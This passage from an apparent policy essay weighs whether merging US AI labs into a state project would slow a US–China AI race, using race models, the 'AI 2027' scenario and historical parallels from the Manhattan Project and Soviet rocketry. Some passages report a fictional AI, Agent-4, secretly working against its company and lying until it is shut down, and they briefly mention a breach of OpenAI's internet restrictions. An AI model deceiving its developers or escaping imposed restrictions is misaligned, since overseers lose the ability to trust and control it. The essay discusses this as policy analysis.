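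Moscow therefore knew about the Manhattan Project for years, but it kept its own program small. It was fighting for survival against Germany, had little uranium, and did not entirely trust its spies' reports. The large effort began after Hiroshima. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, with sweeping powers over people and materials. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, on August 29, 1949. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely year for a first Soviet test.

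Secrecy failed to hide the Manhattan Project from the Soviets, and it delayed them less than the Americans had hoped. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two, so perfect security might have delayed the first Soviet test until 1950 or 1951. It could not have delayed the Soviet decision to build a bomb once the Americans had used one. A shortage of uranium also slowed the Soviet program, much as a shortage of chips may be slowing China now.

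The timing of the Soviet bomb program suggests that proof of a weapon's power provokes a rival more than news of a project does. This is some reason to doubt that announcing a merger would by itself start a Chinese crash program. But the Soviet Union could spare few resources for a bomb until the war with Germany ended. China faces no such emergency, so it could respond to the news alone, and it has already seen what the American labs' models can do.

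In 1946 the United States did offer restraint, through the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled atomic energy, but the Americans would have kept their bombs until that system was working. The Soviet government refused. Stalin might have refused any offer, but this one required him to stop his own program while the United States still had the only bombs. A merged American AI project that offered limits only after pulling far ahead would be asking Beijing to accept a similar disadvantage.

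## Would a merged project use its lead to slow down?

A merger might ease the race between countries even if China never slowed down. The argument is that the merged project would pull further ahead, so it could wait without falling behind. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says the project should gather the best Western scientists, "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that train AI) and protect its models from spies. He says this would give the country a clear lead and time to deal with the dangers.

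For this to work, pooling the labs has to speed up their research, the faster research has to lengthen their lead, and the merged project then has to give up some of that lead by slowing down.

### Does pooling speed up the work?

A merger moves the labs' existing chips from several training efforts into one, so the labs no longer each build much the same model. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's fictional account from 2025 of how AI might escape human control, the leading American company, OpenBrain, has 20 percent of the world's AI compute. It would have 50 percent if the government gave it the data centers of the companies trailing it.

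Research speed grows more slowly than compute, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models two rival countries, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, two and a half times the compute would make OpenBrain's research about 1.6 times as fast.

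Forethought points out that bureaucracy and lost innovation could reduce this gain. Separate labs try different approaches and can copy whichever one works. A single project makes one set of decisions about whom to hire and what to try, and it would probably be less well run than the best of five competing companies. If merging made its research more than a third less productive, the project would be slower than the leading lab is now, despite its extra chips.

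Chips might matter more, and management less, once AI does most of the research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about 50 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster because the copies wait for compute to run their experiments. Pooling chips would help a lot at that point. But it would be a bad time to start merging five companies, and Aschenbrenner himself wants a couple of years' warning to build "a functioning merged lab".

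### Why a leader can stop for longer than its lead

Gan's follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader through diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's speed is

a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

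ln(1 + u)/δ months, with u = δG/a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

If the leader halted, a follower that was six months behind and did all its own research at a steady speed would catch up in six months. A follower that learned mostly from the leader would take longer, because it would run out of things to copy and have to do the remaining research itself. Gan's follower, which is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, needs 12 months to catch up.

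Gan derived the 81 percent by taking the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgment and working out how much diffusion would make them consistent. Nobody has measured it. In the simple version, a 12-month catch-up time implies 94 percent diffusion if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. Gan's calibration also implies that the follower's own research produces as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would. That seems low for China, whose combined effort in *AI 2027* has half as much compute as OpenBrain.

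At the other extreme, Gan considers a follower that is also six months behind, has as much compute as the leader, and copies nothing. It catches up in 4.4 months rather than six because compute keeps growing, so it has more than the leader had when making the same progress. With half the leader's compute, and still copying nothing, it takes six months. The same American lead could therefore allow a long pause or a short one, depending on how much Chinese labs rely on American work.

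### What a merger adds to the lead

Gan doesn't model a merger, but his simple formula gives a rough idea of what pooling would do. If the merged project goes 1.6 times as fast and nothing else changes, its lead settles at about 6.6 months, up from 6. The lead grows so little because a faster leader leaves more to copy, which speeds up the follower too. With this much diffusion, the lead could never exceed about 7.5 months, however fast the leader went. Catch-up time grows more, from 12 months to about 15.5, because the follower has further to go alone after the leader stops.

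Better security directly slows diffusion. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, because the follower picks up less of the leader's advantage each month and has to close more of the gap with its own slower research.

Less diffusion alone lengthens the catch-up time, but the follower with no diffusion at all needs only 4.4 months because it has enough compute to replace everything it used to copy. When Gan cuts diffusion's share of progress from 81 percent to 41 percent and raises the follower's own research enough to keep its initial speed the same, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6. If a secretive American project pushed China into building up its own research, the United States could end up with less time to pause than before. Security helps most if China can't replace what it used to copy, for example because it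 can't get the chips.

### What the extra months are worth

Gan also estimates how much risk a pause would remove. As in his domestic model, the leader's takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The follower races whatever the leader does, and its safety knowledge grows half as fast. In the main version, the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone from the other's.

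If both countries race, the global risk is 80 percent. If the leader spends the first 12 months on safety instead of capability research, the risk falls to 29 percent. The follower needs those same 12 months to catch up, so the two are level when the leader restarts.

If the project also halves diffusion, the same 12-month pause leaves a risk of 25 percent. If it then extends the pause by the three months that better security provides, the risk falls to 18 percent. More than half of the gain from security therefore depends on the project pausing for longer.

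If a merged project moved as slowly as the single lab in Gan's domestic model, which took 69 months because it had no foreign rival, the follower would overtake it in about 14 months. The leader has to spend at least 0.85 percent of its compute on capability research to stay ahead until it finishes. The best fixed share is 2.5 percent, which leaves a global risk of 57 percent.

### Speed limits that backfire

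Two of the speed limits that Gan tests lower the leader's own risk but raise the global risk. The first, a monthly risk ceiling, slows the leader just enough to keep its risk below a set level. The second, a research lag, makes the leader's scientists work with AI models that are some months old. When the follower is ignored, the ceiling reduces the leader's own risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the lag reduces it to 68 percent. When the follower is racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the lag raises it to 87 percent.

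The ceiling and the lag both slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable and most dangerous. The follower, which has no such limit and knows less about safety, catches up at that stage. Its contribution to global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period does better.

| What the leader does | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the follower carries on |
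|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months to do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Spends 2.5% on capability and 5% on safety throughout | 57% | 83% |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses older models for research | 87% | 97% |

The last column drops the assumption that the winner makes everyone safe. Without that assumption, no policy in the table brings the risk below 83 percent. The ceiling and the research lag also no longer backfire, since the ceiling leaves the risk at about 99 percent and the lag lowers it slightly.

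The case for using a lead to work on safety depends heavily on what the leader can do after it wins. If it can neither stop the follower's AI nor defend against it, a pause mostly postpones the catastrophe. If it can do either, it has enough power over China to give Beijing a reason to attack the project before it finishes.

Helping the follower with safety is less threatening. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk after the 12-month pause falls from 94 percent to 47 percent, even when the follower continues to the end. A project that kept its safety methods as secret as its models would lose this benefit.

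All these percentages come from an invented scenario. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the leader's best pause leaves a 49 percent risk instead of 29 percent. Even with different numbers, though, a lead would probably be worth little unless the project waits, and waiting would probably be worth much less if the follower then causes the catastrophe itself.

### Using a lead to make a deal

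The leader could also use its lead to seek an agreement. If both countries stopped for 24 months and kept working on safety, Gan's estimate of global risk would fall to about 7 percent, provided that the first to finish still ended the danger. A lead makes such a deal safer for the leader, which would have time to respond if the follower cheated.

The time a follower would need to catch up by secretly restarting shrinks even while both sides comply, because their compute keeps growing. A follower that restarted on the first day would need 12 months, but one that waited two years would need less than six. In Gan's main example, both countries find the agreement worth its inspection costs for almost 19 months. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the agreement can't start unless inspection becomes cheaper.

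This seems to favor a merger that lengthens the lead, but a bigger lead could also make China less willing to comply. If the leader expects to win 55 percent of the control in a renewed race instead of 50 percent, the follower gains less from the deal and has more reason to cheat. The agreement then holds for about 11 months instead of 19. Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs, so these figures only illustrate the two effects.

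### Would officials agree to wait?

Forethought's most serious objection is political. If the US government merged the labs to beat China, it might find it harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead than the separate labs would have had. Officials who had promised victory would have to explain why the US had stopped while it was ahead.

A merged project would have some advantages over a company in deciding whether to slow down. It could decide alone, it wouldn't lose customers to an American rival, and its leaders would answer to the people a catastrophe would kill. But Aschenbrenner is "not confident" that a government project would be competent to make such choices, and he says its leader's job would be to build AGI "and to build it fast".

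Washington has shown it will hold back a dangerous model. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House in 2026 opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 120 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, instead of about 50, because the model was so good at finding ways to hack software. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the government had no specific legal authority to block the release and no set thresholds for doing so. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called this arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

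This is only weak evidence that officials would pause a project of their own. Stopping training is a harder decision than limiting who may use a model, because limits on use don't reduce the country's lead and can even free up chips to train the next model.

### The two endings of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* imagines that decision in detail. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and the safety team finds signs that it is working against the company. DeepCent, the Chinese competitor, is two months behind. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older model. Others reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that a pause could give China the lead. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to shelve Agent-4 amid a public outcry.

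In the racing ending, superintelligence arrives by December 2027 and humans lose control. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers help show that Agent-4 has been lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. Its replacement speeds up research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, and OpenBrain loses its lead. In November, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. By December, the American and Chinese systems are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute. China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if it can't get that.

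Supporters of a merger expect the project to build a lead and then use it to slow down. In this story, the committee slows down first, while the American labs are still separate, and the government then merges them to make up the lost ground. Officials had planned such a merger months earlier in case China threatened the American lead. The decision to slow down depends on a leak, an angry public and a narrow vote.

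None of this is evidence about what would happen. The AI Futures Project wrote the racing ending as what it found most plausible, then looked for a way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. The group found the second ending harder to write because it had to steer a difficult situation towards a good outcome. It thinks slowing down is the better choice, but it doesn't recommend the rest of that ending.

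The story also makes consolidation easier by giving one company a large lead over its American rivals. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead puts two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain, a scenario much closer to the present market. The group's policy advice has also moved away from consolidation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries.

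### Los Alamos without a German bomb

The Manhattan Project was a state program whose original rival turned out not to be racing. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos examined German physicists' papers in newly captured Strasbourg and found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted more proof and kept the mission searching into 1945, while work on the American bomb continued.

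Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left that December after learning that the Germans had given up. Historians often describe him as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. He later wrote that security officers had suspected him of spying and that he had to hide his reasons for leaving from his colleagues. He recalled that most of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan and a few feared for their careers.

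Work on the bomb sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than between the surrender and the bombing of Japan. Groves also pushed for a test in mid-July, so that President Truman would know the result when he met Stalin at Potsdam. By then, the war with Japan and the coming rivalry with Moscow had given the project's leaders new reasons to hurry.

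This counts against the hope that a state project will slow down once its rival falls behind. A large program has money, staff and momentum, and its leaders can find other uses for what it is building. A merged AI project that pulled well ahead of China might likewise turn to military or economic goals for which speed still mattered.

But the United States was still at war in 1945, and many people believed each month of delay would mean more deaths. By then, the scientists had no reason to think that finishing the bomb would destroy the people who built it. A project that caught its own AI lying would have a reason to stop that the Los Alamos scientists did not have, and a three-month delay is a much smaller request than giving up the weapon.

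Secrecy may be the closest parallel between the Manhattan Project and a merged AI project. Few people outside the Manhattan Project knew enough in late 1944 to ask why it was still moving so fast. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president didn't know about it, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project. In *AI 2027*, the committee slows down only after someone leaks to a newspaper. Security would lengthen a merged project's lead, but it would also make such a leak less likely.

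## Who would still compete from outside the merged project?

In *AI 2027*, the president shuts down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five nearest American competitors. A real merger would probably leave more developers still competing. A developer outside it would need chips, researchers, data and money to stay near the frontier, so the US government could stop it by cutting off any one of these. Chips are the easiest to cut off, because frontier training takes many of them, in buildings that are hard to hide, while data is the hardest, because much of it comes from the public web.

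### American companies and start-ups

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon own enormous data centers and can pay for frontier training with money from their other businesses. If a merger covered only the labs with the best models, these companies would mainly lack top researchers and a competitive model of their own, and the merger could help them get both. Some researchers would leave rather than work under constant surveillance, and if the project stopped selling its newest models, customers would need another supplier. The US government's simplest response would be to bring these companies' data centers into the project too, as Aschenbrenner's joint venture with the cloud companies would do.

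Departing staff could also start new companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and about three years later its Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 at the top of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. These two companies each raised at least $1 billion before releasing a product.

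People who leave a leading lab know which experiments failed, so they can catch up faster than newcomers. The government has little power over them. California, where most of the labs are, won't enforce a contract that stops someone from joining a competitor. Washington could classify the project's methods and prosecute anyone who reused them, but it would struggle to prove where an idea came from. It could more easily stop a start-up from renting chips.

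Without such a barrier, new companies would have good reason to enter. Forethought points out that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both still cover their costs. A merger that removed the existing competitors would leave a larger share of the market for the next competitor.

### London, Paris and published models

Google DeepMind belongs to an American company but has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. The US government could take control of Google's American data centers and the models on them, but it couldn't order people in Britain to work for the project. British ministers can also block takeovers in sensitive industries, including AI, under a 2021 law. The London researchers would be in a weak position on their own, since they depend on Google's chips and Britain has nothing on that scale. Britain would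 probably use the researchers to bargain for a share in the project. If it got none, it would still have much of the expertise needed for a rival lab.

Mistral, a Paris company founded by former DeepMind and Meta researchers, has far less compute than the American labs. It relies on American-designed chips, which Washington could refuse to license for export. But a refusal would antagonize ASML, the Dutch company that became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. ASML is one of America's most important suppliers because it alone makes the machines that can print the most advanced chips.

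Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* considers what allies could threaten if the United States went ahead alone. They could withhold chips or the machines that make them, sell these to China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or build an "Airbus for AGI". Several governments backed Airbus, the European aircraft maker, partly to prevent an American monopoly. It took about three decades to overtake Boeing in deliveries, and a similar pace would be far too slow to matter if AGI is close. Withholding equipment would hurt the United States sooner, but it would also hurt the allies' own companies. The note calls such threats far from likely today, but more plausible if governments come to believe that AGI is near and that they could lose all influence over it.

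The note's answer is to bring American allies into the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes in an international project, and every member would ban frontier training outside it. The proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. France, where Mistral is based, is not among them, though it could buy in later. The note's author has since become more hesitant about the whole idea.

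Publishers of open-weight models need the same resources as anyone else to train their next model, but nobody can recall the models they have already released. Those models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and a start-up that builds on them can skip the most expensive stage of training. The merged project could slow the publishers down by ending public access to its own models, which some publishers appear to copy. It could not stop Chinese companies from publishing, and it could limit their training only through the chip controls that Washington already uses.

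### What the law allows

The most likely legal basis for keeping chips from American outsiders is the Defense Production Act. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Lawfare, 2026) distinguishes the Act's power to set priorities from its power to allocate. The priority power lets the government have its orders filled first. Agencies use it regularly, and its legality is well established. A merged project could use it to buy new AI chips ahead of private customers, but that would not affect the chips already in Meta's data centers.

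The allocation power would go much further. It lets the president distribute materials and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to turn it into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate chips only to companies that met its requirements, or it could order the others to put different work ahead of frontier models. They say this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and think it is unlikely.

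One reason for doubt is that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Another is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive claim vast powers. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently relied on this doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's case would be stronger here, because Congress plainly meant the act to let presidents direct parts of the economy. But he thinks it weakens as the government moves away from priority access to existing products, and a ban on private frontier training would go far beyond such access.

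President Biden's 2023 AI order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training. Critics objected that the law exists to increase production, not restrict it. Bullock and colleagues find this objection unconvincing against a reporting rule, but it would be stronger against a measure whose only purpose was to stop private companies from building something.

The act does not give the government ownership of a lab. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* notes, however, that talk of the act's power during the Covid pandemic led some people to see it as a way to "nationalize" industry. The original act allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

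Most of the remaining powers also lapse unless Congress renews them. Late in 2025 Congress extended them only until January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and a later extension ran to September 30. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would move the date to December 11. On September 2, Trump signed a stopgap funding law that runs to the same date (National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). That law probably included the extension, since the administration invoked the act again in October to boost fuel production (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

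A House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the act for five years but narrow it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would let the president use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That may restrict a president less than it seems, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

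The government may not need to win in court. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic unless it dropped its ban on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein suggests the legal uncertainty may have been intentional, because a credible threat can change a company's behavior before any judge rules. The threat did not work on Anthropic. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, recounts that the dispute ended with the Pentagon designating the company a supply chain risk. A lab willing to accept that kind of punishment could resist a merger for some time.

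A general licensing system would be more legally secure if Congress created it, and Bullock and colleagues think a robust version would almost certainly need new legislation. The law could limit training compute. Forethought's draft treaty bars anyone from exceeding 10^27 operations without the international project's approval. That limit is ten times the level at which Biden's order required reports. A fixed limit weakens as methods improve, so the draft lets the project revise it. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, after two years a developer just under the limit could match what had once taken nine times as much compute.

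Export controls cover chips and unpublished software, and showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The controls generally don't cover software that its owner has published for anyone to use. A lab that expected the federal government to shut it down could therefore publish its model's weights, which would largely exempt them from these rules. Congress could ban such releases, but the ban would face a First Amendment challenge.

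### A monopoly on pre-training only

Forethought also suggests a narrower monopoly, meant to concentrate less power. One project would do the safety testing and all the pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would have to share models close to the state of the art with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. In a stricter version, the project could not sell products or lobby, so it would have fewer ways to turn its technical lead into money or political influence.

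The merger would end the race between American labs to train larger base models. The project could spend three months investigating an ambiguous test result without losing a customer to an American rival. The companies would still race to get the most out of the same model. Because they would all start with nearly the same capabilities, small improvements would decide who won customers, and each company would be tempted to skimp on testing its own changes.

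The danger in that depends on how much ability a company can add after pre-training. Recent experience suggests it can add a lot. OpenAI and DeepSeek gave o1 and R1 their skill at long reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. The attack on Hugging Face and the later breach of OpenAI's internet restrictions also happened after pre-training. A monopoly that stopped at pre-training would leave this later stage to competing companies. If the project also took over large reinforcement learning runs, the companies could do less harm, but the arrangement would be much closer to a full merger.

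Today, a lab that wants to move faster has rivals who would be glad to see it delayed. Under the monopoly, every company would make money from the next base model, so they could all lobby together for an earlier release. Forethought itself worries that nothing would force the project to respect its limits. Competition forces a company to sell good products cheaply, but a government can change a rule that tells its own project to share. China would also remain a competitor, and its companies would not have to wait for the American project's next model.

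### If the merger misses one strong lab

Leaving one lab out of the merger can remove more of the benefit than that lab's size suggests. In the earlier example built on Gan's model, merging three American labs that face an equally strong foreign lab lowers the threshold for accepting a month's delay from 10.6 percent to 5.0 percent. Merging only two of the three lowers it to 8.3 percent, so about 60 percent of the benefit is lost.

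The calculation assumes the lab left out stays level with the project. It might instead fall behind, since the project would have two labs' chips, and a distant rival is easier to ignore. Or it might gain ground by hiring the researchers who refused to join the project and serving the customers the project turned away.

Both sides would have new reasons to hurry. The lab outside would fear that the government might close or absorb it, and could try to become too important to close. Officials who had spent public money on the project would not want a private company to beat it. They could also expand the merger or ban the remaining competitor, so a partial merger might not last long.

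### Hurrying to join

Expecting a merger could make the labs race harder before it happened. If each lab's share in the project depended on how strong it was on the day of the merger, each would want to look as strong as possible by then. This is reasoning from incentives, as there is no public evidence that any lab is speeding up because it expects a merger.

Suppose four equal labs expect to divide ownership by how many AI chips each has. A lab that buys 20 percent more than the others raises its share from 25 percent to almost 29 percent. If all four do it, nobody's share changes, but the industry has 20 percent more chips. Dividing ownership by the quality of each lab's newest model would be worse, because a lab could raise its share by skipping tests and releasing early. The incentive would be strongest if the labs expected something like the merger in *AI 2027*, where the leader gets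 most of its competitors' compute.

Labs might also offer to loosen their safety rules. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted them for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work too. That dispute was over military contracts, not a merger, but it suggests that labs may place fewer restrictions on the government when they compete for its favor.

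The effect could also go the other way. Owners who expected the government to take their lab for a low, fixed price would gain little from investing in it, and might cut research and earn what they could from existing models. To avoid a rush, the government could base each lab's share on its position on a date before anyone expected a merger. That would work only if the labs believed the government would keep to that date, and they would have a strong incentive to lobby for a later one.

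### Britain and the Atomic Energy Act

The United States has shut a close ally out of a strategic technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 excluded Britain from American work on the atomic bomb. British scientists had helped persuade Washington that the bomb was feasible, and about two dozen people from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos. Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed in 1943 to work together on the bomb, and in 1944 to continue after the war. They kept both agreements secret, so most members of Congress knew nothing about them when they passed the act.

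The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the sole owner of the material for bombs and, with minor exceptions, of the plants that produced it. It also barred officials from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. The monopoly held at home, where private companies could not own nuclear reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. But Britain tested its own bomb off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952.

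Exclusion under the act did not start the British program, which was already under way. Clement Attlee's government announced an atomic research center in October 1945 and decided that December to build a reactor for making plutonium, about eight months before Truman signed the act. Cooperation was already breaking down by then, and in April 1946 Truman refused to help Britain build its production plants. A small group of ministers formally approved the bomb in January 1947, after the act had passed.

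British leaders had reasons to build their own bomb that American cooperation would not have removed. They feared that the United States might withdraw from Europe again, and they wanted more influence in Washington. In October 1946, after his American counterpart had talked down to him, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told colleagues that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on it. Margaret Gowing, the program's official historian, described the decision as almost instinctive for a country that still saw itself as a great power.

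Exclusion probably did more to shape Britain's bomb program than to start it. Britain had to spend money and time recreating much of what the Americans already had. In 1949 the two governments discussed a combined program that would have supplied Britain with some American-made bombs and limited its separate effort. The talks collapsed after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy in early 1950. An ally with a share in an American AI project might likewise scale back its own lab, even if it would not give it up.

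An allied AI lab might put little pressure on a merged project, at least while the lab trailed well behind and its government remained friendly. The British bomb did little to speed up the American program, which was competing with the Soviet Union. But an allied lab could still take risks, as Britain did. By 1957 Harold Macmillan's government was hurrying to build a hydrogen bomb, partly to persuade Washington to resume cooperation. Engineers had reduced the safety margins of the Windscale reactors to make material for the bomb, and that October one of the reactors caught fire and released radioactive fallout over England. Macmillan kept the full report on the accident secret to avoid discouraging the Americans from cooperating. Congress changed the law the following year, and the two countries began sharing weapons designs again.

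## Do teams inside a state program still race one another?

A merged project could take in every American lab and still contain rivals. Its teams would all want chips for their own experiments, and somebody would have to decide whose model to train next. The merger would also bring together people who have fallen out before. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competing company, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has sued OpenAI.

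Unlike separate companies, teams inside a state program would at least have a common owner who could order them all to wait. But governments have owned competing teams before and have often let them race.

### A market inside the Soviet state

State design bureaus, each led by a powerful chief designer, developed the Soviet Union's missiles and spacecraft. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes a kind of market among them, in which the military could ask several bureaus for designs and then choose one. Bureaus needed large contracts to prosper, and often to survive, so chief designers exaggerated what their systems could do and promised dates they were unlikely to meet.

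The Military-Industrial Commission, which the government set up in December 1957, had to choose between the designers' proposals. Its leaders came mostly from the missile industry and knew little about spaceflight. They were also afraid of offending the designers' friends in the party leadership, so they often approved several proposals for the same task. In the late 1960s, Leonid Brezhnev couldn't decide between new intercontinental missiles from two chief designers, Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel. He paid for both, and Siddiqi thinks this wasted billions of rubles.

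Each designer also claimed that the Americans were ahead in his field and that only he could catch them. Soviet officials had trouble telling real American programs from journalists' speculation, so a designer could find support for almost any claim. Competing with one another therefore gave designers a reason to exaggerate the American threat. Teams in a merged AI project would have the same reason to exaggerate every Chinese advance.

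### Korolev and Glushko

Sergei Korolev's bureau built the rocket that launched Sputnik. In 1960 he won approval for a much larger one, the N1, which later became the Soviet Moon rocket. He expected Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, to supply its engines. The two had known each other since the early 1930s and had denounced each other under pressure during Stalin's terror.

By 1961 Korolev and Glushko disagreed about what the N1 should burn. Korolev wanted liquid oxygen and kerosene, which could lift more and were not toxic, but the oxygen had to stay extremely cold. Glushko wanted nitrogen tetroxide and a hydrazine fuel, which are poisonous but ignite on contact and can be stored at ordinary temperatures. The armed forces liked storable propellants because a fueled missile could stand ready for launch. Glushko could therefore use much the same engines for military customers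 and for the N1.

A commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, spent two weeks reviewing the N1 in July 1962. Korolev's and Glushko's sides gave very different cost estimates, and both cited American practice to support their opposing conclusions. Korolev estimated that his choice would require an initial investment of 8.1 million rubles and Glushko's 18.9 million. The commission voted unanimously for Korolev.

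Glushko still refused to build oxygen engines for the N1. Khrushchev invited him and Korolev to his country house but failed to reconcile them. The work went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, a designer of aircraft engines who had never flown a rocket engine. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) reports that one of Kuznetsov's early engines went through 57 ground firings in the first eleven months of 1962, and only eight were completely successful.

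The commission compared the options with some care and made a defensible choice, but it could not make the country's best engine designer cooperate. An American government that put rival AI researchers in one building could have the same trouble, especially since the researchers could resign.

Glushko's hostility might have been useful, because he knew more about engines than anyone and had every reason to look for faults in Kuznetsov's. After one ground test went wrong, he told the government that the engine was bad and not fit for the N1. But he also wanted the contract, and he had reopened the question so often that Keldysh told him the arguments were a waste of time. Some of Kuznetsov's engineers got on better with Glushko's staff and often visited his bureau to exchange information. Kuznetsov's people eventually got the design to work, and in 2013 an American company flew its Antares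 rocket with two of the engines, which had been in storage for almost 40 years.

### Overlapping Moon projects

In the 1960s, Korolev, Yangel and Chelomei all proposed ways to reach the Moon, and the state spent money on several of them.

| Project | Chief designer | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Korolev | Land a cosmonaut on the Moon | Chosen for the landing in August 1964; suspended in 1974 |
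| Soyuz complex | Korolev | Fly a crew around the Moon | Approved by December 1963; lost the mission in August 1964 |
| R-56 | Yangel | Launch heavy payloads, including lunar craft | Approved in April 1962; canceled in June 1964 |
| LK-1 | Chelomei | Fly one cosmonaut around the Moon | Chosen in August 1964; replaced in 1965 |
| UR-700 | Chelomei, with Glushko's engines | Land a cosmonaut on the Moon | Received money while the N1 was in production; dropped in 1968 |

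The Soviet government did not commit to a Moon landing until August 3, 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy announced the American goal. Its decree assigned the landing to Korolev, for 1967 or 1968, and the flight around the Moon to Chelomei, for early 1967. Less than two years earlier, the leadership had approved Korolev's plan for the flight around the Moon. Siddiqi considers this evidence of "astounding confusion".

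The decree did not end the contest. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race*, Korolev kept trying to take over Chelomei's project while running his own, and he partly succeeded. Chelomei lost his main supporter when Khrushchev fell in October 1964, and a year later the government decided to put a spacecraft from Korolev's bureau on Chelomei's rocket. The Federation of American Scientists adds that rival bureaus went beyond designs and built hardware before the leadership chose between them. By then, officials had already paid for much of the duplication.

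The American competition was real, but fear of losing to it mostly didn't drive the Soviet political leadership. It took pressure from Korolev, a designer who was short of money, to bring the government into the race. Khrushchev wanted to be ahead but was reluctant to pay, and in June 1963 he wavered when Korolev estimated the cost of a moon landing at 10 to 12 billion rubles. Korolev kept pressing him, partly to compete with Apollo and partly to save the N1, for which the armed forces had found no use. In May 1964, Korolev drafted a letter to Brezhnev complaining that the year's money for the launch site had shrunk from 11 million rubles to 4 million and warning that the United States was overtaking the Soviet Union in space.

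### The ground test that Korolev skipped

The N1's first stage was originally designed with 24 engines. Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon* explains that Korolev's bureau added six more so that a single rocket could launch the whole lunar craft. As early as March 1963, the bureau's engineers were considering flying the first stage without ever firing the complete assembly on the ground.

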